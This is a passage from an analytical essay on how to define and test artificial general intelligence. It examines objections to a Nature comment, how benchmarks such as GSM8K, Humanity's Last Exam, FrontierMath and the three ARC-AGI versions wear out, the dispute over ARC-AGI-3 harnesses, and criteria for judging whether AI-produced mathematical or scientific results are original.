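5. So, in Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Daniel Story objected to the first premise in the discussion under the Daily Nous article. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story replied that the alien might be intelligent and still fail their definition, if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans do. Chen and his colleagues could fix this by leaving movement out of the definition from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

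*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a reader who knows OpenAI's charter will take "AGI has arrived" to mean that machines outperform people at most paid work. The comment doesn't argue for that claim, and it rejects profitability as a standard for intelligence.

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought the *Nature* comment dealt with goals too quickly. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and his colleagues concede that language models don't act on their own initiative, but answer that the Oracle of Delphi, if its answers were accurate, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. That may be right, but it is a choice about how to define general intelligence. The charter requires autonomy, DeepMind's scale grades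 it separately, and the *Nature* comment doesn't require it. Three judges, each using a different one of these texts, could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The third premise, that we should judge machines as we judge people, met the most resistance. Eryk Salvaggio traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, a theory that explains minds by what they do, whatever they are made of. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) regards the result as an illusion. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that we know not only how other people behave but also that they have human brains. He compared judging a machine to shopping for apples. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knows the shop is full of skilled imitations should look harder.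 Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine, but his comparison doesn't establish how much weaker, or whether the machine's intelligence is only an imitation.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that text prediction alone can't explain. Engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. Vannacci sees no such alternative explanation for human behaviour, because nobody fully understands how human minds work.

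No computer could meet that condition, because a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. A brain would also fail if neuroscientists fully explained it, even though people would still be intelligent. Saying that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it gets a new mathematics problem right. Leon Bergen made this point about the whole field when he said, "we do not understand why we were successful."

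Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus attacked the fourth premise in a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version on Marcus's blog. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that a model can do well on benchmarks, which developers often train for, and still do badly when conditions change a little. Their best example is a study in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched, but when evidence was thin, people became less sure and the models stayed confident. Such false confidence leads to worse decisions as well as different ones, so it isn't enough to reply, as Chen and his colleagues could, that a machine needn't think in a human way.

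The same reply accuses Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI, and says that its original meaning, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, stayed broadly stable for many years. That history is doubtful, because a survey about twenty years ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The reply also gives no evidence that Chen and his colleagues ever accepted the older meaning, so it doesn't show that they moved the goalposts.

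Part of the reply is also out of date. It discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems partly because some of those problems were obscure, but later in 2026 AI also helped mathematicians solve famous ones. The reply's point about reliability doesn't depend on mathematics and still needs an answer.

Chen and his colleagues acknowledge that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" for their standard, but write that we can recognize clear cases without one. People clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators clearly don't. But language models were the disputed case, and the comment offers nothing that would settle a disagreement between two judges about them.

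### A vague boundary

Some critics conclude that nobody should try to settle on a definition of AGI. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats "AI" as a marketing label for a mixed collection of technologies and AGI as an even vaguer promise. Other critics say that every definition of intelligence rests on unstated value judgments. When researchers give musical ability one point and calculus two, or leave out caring for a child, they are deciding which abilities matter. On this view, disagreement about AGI is partly disagreement about which machines are worth building, and no experiment will settle it.

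The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied that we may be able to say one model is closer to AGI than another even if we can't say where AGI begins. Similarly, nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but adding sand to a small pile brings it closer to being one.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, and higher in seven. Its overall score therefore can't be lower than GPT-4's, whatever weights the judges choose, so people with very different values can agree that it was a step towards AGI.

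The weight given to each ability affects how a machine compares with a person. A model may be far better than a graduate at mathematics and far worse at remembering what happened last week, so the result depends on which ability gets most of the weight. Further progress in mathematics won't settle the matter for someone who cares mainly about memory. Everyone would agree that a machine had matched people only if it did so at every ability on everyone's list. By then it would be far ahead of them at most of those abilities, and it would have met some people's criteria years before it met others'.

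People often deal with vague boundaries by choosing a line. Nobody knows the exact minute when dusk turns into night, but a law can require drivers to switch on their headlights half an hour after sunset. This line is arbitrary, but it works well because everyone knows it in advance and no one mistakes it for a scientific discovery. A line for AGI could work the same way in a contract or regulation, but it would be a mistake to treat crossing it as the moment a machine began to think.

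## Why fixed benchmarks wear out, and whether a fixed rule for making tests can replace them

A fixed threshold for AGI is useful only if the test behind it keeps measuring the same thing. Most benchmarks stop doing so within a few years, because their questions stay the same while the training data and developers' methods change. A high score then no longer supports the conclusion it would have supported at the start.

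### How a set of questions loses its meaning

The best-known cause is contamination, which happens when test problems end up in a model's training data. OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and copies soon spread online. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on these, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets, so they could do the arithmetic.

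Developers can also train for a test without seeing any of its questions. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles that people solve without special knowledge, and the official scores come from puzzles that the makers keep private. But a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type will be unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives evidence that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The model had evidently seen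 a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had seen the private puzzles.

The third problem is weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure the ability it is named for. A benchmark can have this flaw from the first day. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks that defined the ability they were testing, nearly half used a contested definition. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence that the test measured the ability, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Without statistical tests, readers can easily mistake luck for progress. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a rival with 84 may be no better.

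### Two exams that were meant to be very hard

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. To make it hard, the organizers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. This can also raise the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, 10 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models can answer 80 per cent of the 90 sound ones. The organizers throw out the 72 that the models answer correctly and keep the other 18. They also keep all 10 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer doesn't match the official one. The share of faulty questions rises from 10 per cent to 36 per cent (10 out of 28).

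Those figures are invented, but the exam did have this problem. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's makers later put the figure at about 18 per cent. Either way, a perfect score in those subjects would be a bad sign, because a system could get one only by reproducing the mistakes.

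GPT-6 Astra, using tools, scored 57.2 per cent on the exam, according to AGI Society. The exam's makers had said in advance that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show AGI or the ability to do research independently. Anyone who accepted that statement can repeat it now without moving the goalposts.

FrontierMath has worn out faster. Epoch AI, a research group, introduced it in November 2024 with original problems that take specialists hours or days, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to resist AI "for several years at least". Epoch later added a harder tier, Tier 4, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it less than two years after Tao's forecast. The benchmark is therefore close to saturated, meaning that its scores can show almost no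 difference between strong models.

FrontierMath's makers had also limited in advance what a high score could show by using only problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a number. This leaves out writing proofs and open-ended exploration, which are much of what mathematicians do. There was also a dispute over OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch disclosed only after the benchmark's launch that OpenAI had paid for the original problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch had kept some problems back as a check. Access isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders had to trust that OpenAI had kept to the agreement.

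### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019, with his paper defining intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines enclose some of the black cells, and the rule is to paint the enclosed cells yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help, and a few examples are too little data for ordinary statistical learning.

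The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was meant to test whether a system could work out a new rule from very little data. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the best contest entry reached 53.5 per cent by training further on each puzzle's examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent when it used far more computing power.

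ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, to test how well a system handles more complex reasoning. People spent an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about five minutes on one from the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best contest score that year as 24 per cent, and the winning team had trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles. By July 2026, leading models scored above 90 per cent.

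The foundation replaced the second version partly because training on generated puzzles had made both sets of grids unreliable, and partly because it wanted to test something that still pictures can't test. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or says what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, form a theory, choose a goal and plan. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

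Finishing a game isn't enough for a full score, because the foundation also counts moves. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²,

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. "Human moves" is the median among the people who finished that level. A system that needs 100 moves where people need 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, so blindly trying everything earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more than early ones.

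The table shows how scores changed. Most figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A dash means no figure.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
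| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The first version lasted about five years and the second just over one. Scores on the third rose from below 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than six months, if we accept the figures in the last column.

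### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 has two columns because of a dispute about what a model may remember between moves. Models like these reason privately before they answer. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the notes the model writes down, so its private reasoning is lost after each move.

OpenAI objected in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI turned on two features that it offers to all its business customers. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

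The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the testers report the settings and the cost.

The foundation tested Astra both ways and, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the scores at every level of reasoning effort:

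| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its own notes. The table's figure of 35.2 per cent for the standard harness with no reasoning is odd because it is twice the score at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, much of the standard score depends on how much a model happens to write down.

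With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected systems that could finish the games to need many more moves than people, and it acknowledged that this was wrong.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol had played with the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that her own publication had made this comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

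#### Which number the criterion called for

Under the launch rules as written, the answer is 62.7. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* states that the official ranking will not use a harness and that every model will get the same instructions. But these rules are meant to exclude preparation aimed at ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI built its memory feature for all its customers, not for the test. Chollet drew this distinction about five weeks before Astra came out, so he didn't invent it to raise or lower Astra's score.

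The comparison with people is another reason to prefer the 99.9 figure. The people who set the human standard could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who forgot her plan after every move, except for what she had written down, would play badly, but nobody would conclude that she couldn't learn.

The lower number is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which no model in the table has done yet. That requirement is defensible, but it is an additional one. A bet on "100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the harness. ARC Prize now labels the two results separately.

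*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported about 99 per cent on the public games using the kind of harness that Chollet ruled out, in which models write each game's rules as a program and test it. When a game went badly, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran it with a stronger model and kept the better score. The foundation never verified the result, and it doesn't count scores on public games, since a program that replays recorded human moves scores 100 per cent on them. In the foundation's own early tests, a harness that researchers had built around three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one other game but left it at 0 on another.

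We can't tell from either of Astra's numbers whether OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, which would also count as preparation for the test by the technical report's standard. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so such training is less useful, though it still helps some.

### What a full score was supposed to mean

When Astra's results came out, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Neither *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nor the technical report contains those words. But the report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that will need new versions, which implies that beating one version wouldn't be enough. It would have been better to say this plainly in the launch documents.

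The foundation was less cautious about low scores. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (spring 2026), it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This is consistent with its caution about high scores if an AGI would have to pass the games but passing them wouldn't prove AGI, provided that a pass still counts as some evidence. ARC Prize did count Astra's result, calling it "meaningful progress towards generalization".

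The claim that people score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means only that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. On the 25 public games, people finished in 145 of 342 recorded attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on those games. Some people may have given up early, since they had 90 minutes for several games and earned only $5 for each one they finished. Even so, Astra was compared with the median of the people who succeeded, rather than with the typical tester.

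Human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the 55 games in the set. The foundation defines AGI as acquiring any skill a person can "as efficiently as a human can", and chose to measure efficiency only in moves. Astra would be far less efficient than people if the measure were money or the amount of prior training.

### Fixing the rule that makes the tests

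If any fixed set of questions wears out, we could keep the same rule for making questions and write new ones for each test. Chollet proposed such a rule in his December 2024 comments on o3, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Developers can't train on tasks that don't exist yet, and people can cite the same standard however many versions of the test come out.

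José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed in 2010 to let a computer make the tests. Their "anytime" test generates small worlds at random and rewards or punishes the system for what it does in them. The worlds get harder as the system succeeds, and the examiner can stop at any time and have a rough score. The idea comes from an earlier formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which in simplified form is

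intelligence = the sum, over all possible worlds, of 2^(−L) × average reward,

where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the world. Each extra bit halves a world's weight, so a world that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1,024 times less. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used a measure of simplicity that a computer can work out, and sampled worlds instead of adding them all up.

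With a fixed rule for making tests, no one has to decide which tasks are interesting, and the test isn't designed to favour humans. But someone still has to choose the programming language, and the length of a world's description depends on that choice. The greater difficulty is construct validity, or whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and several colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, an elementary program that learns from rewards, and the two scored about the same. Since Q-learning can do almost nothing else that people can, the researchers concluded that the test was missing something important. A generator can also wear out. If it makes only one family of tasks, a developer can run it a million times and train on the results, as developers could with ARC's grids.

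Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, suggested in early 2026 that a human judge should choose the tasks. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional, and works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video calls. The judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Keeping the task secret serves Ng's aim of preventing developers from tuning their systems to published questions.

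Ng's test also resembles real work much more closely than a grid does. But one job, however long, is weak evidence of general ability, and a judge who knows current systems can pick a job they do well or badly. To make the test binding, the organizers would need to draw jobs at random from an agreed list of occupations, and use enough of them that a single lucky draw didn't matter.

### Whether the new versions move the goalposts

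Someone who thinks ARC Prize moves the goalposts can point to a pattern in which models fail each version at launch, the foundation cites the failure as evidence that AGI isn't here, models pass, and the foundation releases a harder version. Each version is designed around what current systems can't do, so a low first score is close to guaranteed and is little evidence of the size of the remaining gap. The ability being tested has also changed, from finding a rule to combining rules to exploring a game.

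In Chollet's defence, he stated the rule before versions 2 and 3 existed. In the same comments, he predicted that o3 might score below 30 per cent on version 2 while a smart person without training scored over 95. He would have been wrong if people had found the new puzzles hard or o3 had found them easy. The foundation also hasn't withdrawn credit for the earlier versions. It publishes all three scores side by side and wrote that Astra "clears this bar".

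The defence is better, at least up to version 3. Changing the tasks while keeping the rule isn't moving the goalposts, just as a school can fairly write a new exam each year on the same syllabus. But the rule is that tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, and the foundation has kept to the second half more strictly than the first. People took half a minute per puzzle in version 1 and five minutes in version 2. In version 3, a successful attempt at a game typically took eight minutes, and many attempts failed. If we required eight in ten people to succeed, only one of the 25 public games would count as easy.

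If test makers have to use tasks that more and more people fail to find something AI can't do, the gap between AI and people is closing, whatever the latest launch score is. A forecaster could track this by looking each year at the tasks the best system fails and recording the highest share of ordinary people who can do any one of them.

Version 4 may break the rule altogether. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and wants it to test an "invention gap" with tasks that require original ideas. ARC Prize has also mentioned open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself as possible subjects. Most people have never invented anything of note, and hardly anyone can improve an AI system. If ordinary people can't do the tasks in version 4, a machine's failure on them doesn't count as failing Chollet's test. The foundation could still build a valuable benchmark of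 invention, but it should then say that it has adopted a new criterion and that Astra's result under the old one still stands.

### When no machine could satisfy the rule

Chollet's rule is the claim that nobody can create a certain kind of task. A single such task would refute it, but failed attempts to create one can't prove it, because somebody might succeed later. Unless the search has a limit, a sceptic can always ask for more time.

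A long enough search will also find a kind of task where people outperform an AI, even if such tasks are rare. Suppose an AI does at least as well as people on 99 per cent of the kinds of task that people find easy. A team that tries 300 kinds at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one where the AI does worse (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The team could build a benchmark entirely from that kind and truthfully report that people succeed on it and the AI fails.

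Such a search would find failures in most people too. A colour-blind man might fail a coloured grid that nearly everybody else finds easy, and a woman who can't recognize faces would fail to pick her neighbour out of a crowd. Both have general intelligence, but under the strict rule, failing one such task would be enough to deny it to a machine.

Other tasks are easy for people because they have human bodies and senses, such as saying whether soup is too salty, which of two pictures produces an optical illusion, or how their knee feels. A system with a different body and senses might never match people on all of these, however intelligent it was, just as people would fail an equivalent test set by machines. A test maker can also make an intelligent machine do badly by taking away its memory, since almost any task is hard for a system that has to start again after each step.

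The rule can hold both sides to a result if they agree on the terms of the search in advance. For example, they could give a team of designers one year, an agreed budget and 100 kinds of task to try. The tasks would have to work on an ordinary screen, and at least eight in ten randomly chosen adults would have to manage each one within fifteen minutes. The AI would keep its usual memory. If it did worse than the adults on no more than two of the 100 kinds, the sceptic would concede that it can learn everyday tasks as people do. The sides would allow two failures because people have blind spots too, and they would have to agree on that number before the designers began.

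## When a research result counts as original

Test makers whose questions keep becoming obsolete can use open problems instead, because a machine can't have memorized an answer that nobody has found yet. Specialists cared about these problems before machines tried them, so nobody can dismiss them as puzzles invented for the test, and in mathematics a computer can check the answer. Original research therefore appeals both to enthusiasts who want proof that machines think and to sceptics who want a test that machines can't pass by practising.

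Most people never solve an open problem, so original research can't be a requirement for human-like thinking. It might be sufficient evidence of it, but people first have to agree on what makes a result original.

### New to the machine or new to the world

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished two kinds of creativity. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A girl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is psychologically creative, even though the Greeks had already proved it.

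Boden thought psychological creativity matters more for understanding how a mind works, since the girl's reasoning is the same whether or not some Greek once reasoned the same way. But it is hard to show that an idea is new to a language model, because the model has learned from more text than anyone can check. An idea that is new to the world must also be new to the model, so people use historical creativity as evidence of psychological creativity, which works only if the idea is in fact new to the world.

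Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 and named it after Ada Lovelace, who had said that Babbage's engine could not originate anything. To pass, a machine must produce something by a process it can repeat, rather than through a hardware fault. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it did so.

None of these conditions requires the output to be new, and language models can meet them too easily. When a Claude model first added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers couldn't have explained how, so the sum would have passed. Once they traced the method in 2025, it would no longer have passed, although the model was still adding in the same way. But if "the model predicts text" counts as an explanation of every output, no language model can ever pass. The Lovelace test therefore measures how well people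 understand a machine, and judging whether a result is original requires a different criterion.

### Five conditions

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the claim that AI can do mathematical research as a template in which the word "some" appears eight times: some AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision, and so on. The claim is almost impossible to deny if nobody replaces "some" with specifics.

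The following five conditions cover most of the blanks.

| Condition | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|
| New | Who looks for earlier solutions, published or not, and for how long |
| Important | Who ranks the problems, and when |
| Unaided | What people may contribute, and which records have to show it |
| Correct | Who or what checks the result, and what else has to be right for it to stand |
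| Not picked from many tries | Which problems the system attempts, with a promise to publish every outcome |

### New

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, and OpenAI's researchers deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

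GPT-5 found the solutions in existing papers rather than working them out itself, so they were original in neither of Boden's senses. Finding them was still useful, because Bloom, who tracks these problems, had missed the papers.

A literature search can't find unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more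 than Anthropic suggested. According to *The New York Times*, Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

If Anthropic is right and nobody steered the agents towards the answer, the agents independently reached a result that was new to Claude but that the Copenhagen team had already found. Checking this would require records of the training data and of every instruction the agents received. A criterion can avoid the problem by using only questions whose answers nobody has typed into an AI system.

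A newly proved theorem may rest mostly on known methods. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. One manuscript proves a large part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about prime numbers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, rate its significance as unprecedented but aren't sure that it is very original, because the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that "nothing in math is totally without precedent", so a criterion that demands completely new methods would exclude nearly all human mathematics too. It is much easier to agree in advance on what counts as a new theorem than on how new its ideas must be.

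### Important

For a solution to an open problem to count as original, someone has to say which problems matter, preferably before a machine solves any of them. Otherwise, anyone could meet the criterion by inventing a problem that nobody has bothered to try, such as finding the remainder when a particular thousand-digit number is divided by 97.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes up to that August came on Erdős problems. But these problems range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone has worked on. In April 2026, Bloom listed the ten he considered most important. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Because the list came first, nobody can say that Bloom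 chose his ten to play that result up or down.

Bloom later chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for a benchmark, based on their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four solved none.

That result is compatible with the successes Quanta reported. AI had solved some of the problems by August, so Bloom was choosing from the remaining ones. Like each new version of ARC-AGI, a list of only unsolved problems makes machines look weaker than the older list would. Forecasters who want to measure progress should keep using the older list and count how many of its problems AI has solved.

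Leech and colleagues mention another ranking, of the 500 most important open problems in all of mathematics. OpenAI's October manuscripts include proofs for 90 of them. AI systems made the ranking, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI can rank problems by importance.

### Unaided

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all its points. It gives a method that uses no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. In his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify,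 simplify and clarify.

Their statement is fairly credible because researchers build careers on having ideas, and these three gave the credit away. A company that sells the model has the opposite incentive, so its claims are less credible without records. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. After an earlier release of ten results in August, Willison (2026) welcomed the formal proofs but wanted to see the prompts.

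Even the statement by Khanna, Putterman and Song leaves "main" and "minimal" undefined. Someone has to choose the problem, decide which partial answers look promising and notice when the model has gone wrong. A criterion could allow people only to choose the problem and type it in, and require them to publish the complete exchange.

An AI system can also get help from people who never worked with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on.

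Relying on earlier work doesn't make the proof unoriginal, since all mathematicians do it. But without proper credit, readers can't easily tell what the AI added. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had reported a similar dispute in August. One critic, Fournier-Facio, argued that OpenAI now participates fully in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it already met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. If a criterion requires a list of borrowed ideas before judging starts, the judges can at least argue about the list rather than the author's honesty.

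### Correct

As with the Riemann proof, a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The statement of the October result on prime numbers takes nine lines and uses mathlib's definition of the central function. Leech and colleagues point out that this leaves little room for cheating. A statement that needs pages of new definitions takes much longer to compare.

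About 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers had to check the others, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs within four days of the release, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

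Three withdrawals out of 722 is a tiny share, but it includes only the errors people noticed within a day. The two dependent papers show that a result can fail because of a mistake elsewhere. Another manuscript in the batch answers a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, and its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. A criterion should therefore count a result only when everything it depends on has passed the same check. For a proof that only people have read, the sides could agree to wait a year and count it if it still stands.

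Lean can also confirm a proof that no human understands. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, which received more than 600 replies from mathematicians when it asked how AI companies should release results. It restates the rule that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The rule is a good one for people who publish papers, but it isn't a test of originality, because a correct proof found by a machine is no less new if nobody can follow it.

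### Not picked from many tries

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao said of AI in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI released its ten results in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

In October OpenAI said it had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, and had results on 372, or 9 per cent. According to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried.

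Counting the failed attempts also raises the computing time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. If the failed attempts took just as long, the model used about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress (4,000 attempts × 3 hours / 372 problems).

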